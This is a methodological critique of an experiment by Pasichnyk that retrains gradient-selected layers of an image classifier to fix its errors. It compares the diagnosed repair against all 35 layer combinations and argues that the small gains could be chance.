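The repair was to retrain the top three layers for 30 passes while keeping the other layers frozen. This corrected 55 errors but introduced 49 new ones, so accuracy rose from 95.48% to 95.54%. On a second network with 453 errors, the same repair corrected 62 and introduced 55.

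These are some of the results when Pasichnyk tried all 35 choices on the second network. Each row lists its layers from the largest gradient to the smallest:

| Rank | Net errors corrected | Retrained layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | layer3, conv1, bn1 |
| 2 | 15 | layer3, layer4, bn1 |
| 3 | 14 | conv1, layer2, bn1 |
| 11 | 7 | layer3, conv1, layer2 (diagnosed) |
| 33 | −13 | layer1, layer4, bn1 |
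| 34 | −14 | layer4, bn1, fc |
| 35 | −20 | layer1, layer4, fc |

A random choice would rank 11th or better with probability 11/35 (0.31), so the result is not good evidence that the diagnosis beat chance. The group bn1 appears in all of the top three combinations, although it had the second-smallest gradient. Its total gradient may have been small because it has only 128 weights.

The gradient ranking was still somewhat informative. Retraining the 15 combinations that included layer3, the group with the largest gradient, corrected 6.2 errors on average, while retraining the other 20 added 1.4 errors. The three groups with the smallest gradients (layer4, bn1 and fc) came 34th of 35 when retrained together. Pasichnyk concludes that the ranking is a reliable guide to which groups not to retrain. That seems a little too strong, because bn1 and layer4 were also in the combination that came second.

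All of these effects are tiny. The best and worst results differ by 38 images out of 10,000, or about 0.4 percentage points of accuracy. Retraining the diagnosed layers changed whether 117 test images were classified correctly. If each was equally likely to change in either direction, the net result would typically vary by about 11 images, so a gain of 7 could easily be chance. The diagnosed repair gave similar gains when repeated (7 and 8), but another combination corrected 22 errors in one experiment and only 9 in the next.

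This repair was also unlikely to help much because it reused the same training images, which the network already fitted almost perfectly. If the network mistakes brown deer for dogs because the training set has too few brown deer, retraining conv1 on the same images adds no new examples to learn from. The experiment therefore fairly tests this way of choosing layers, but not whether colour, texture or shape caused the errors.

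Its most useful lesson is to compare a diagnosed repair with undiagnosed ones. An earlier version compared the chosen layers with only a handful of random choices, and Pasichnyk says this made the diagnosis look successful. When there are too many alternatives to try them all, 19 random ones are a reasonable minimum, because a useless diagnosis would then come first only one time in 20. The alternatives should use the same number of layers or images and the same amount of training as the diagnosed repair. For a suspected shortcut, one could balance the training set for each of 19 other attributes in turn and check whether balancing for the diagnosed one improves worst-group accuracy the most.
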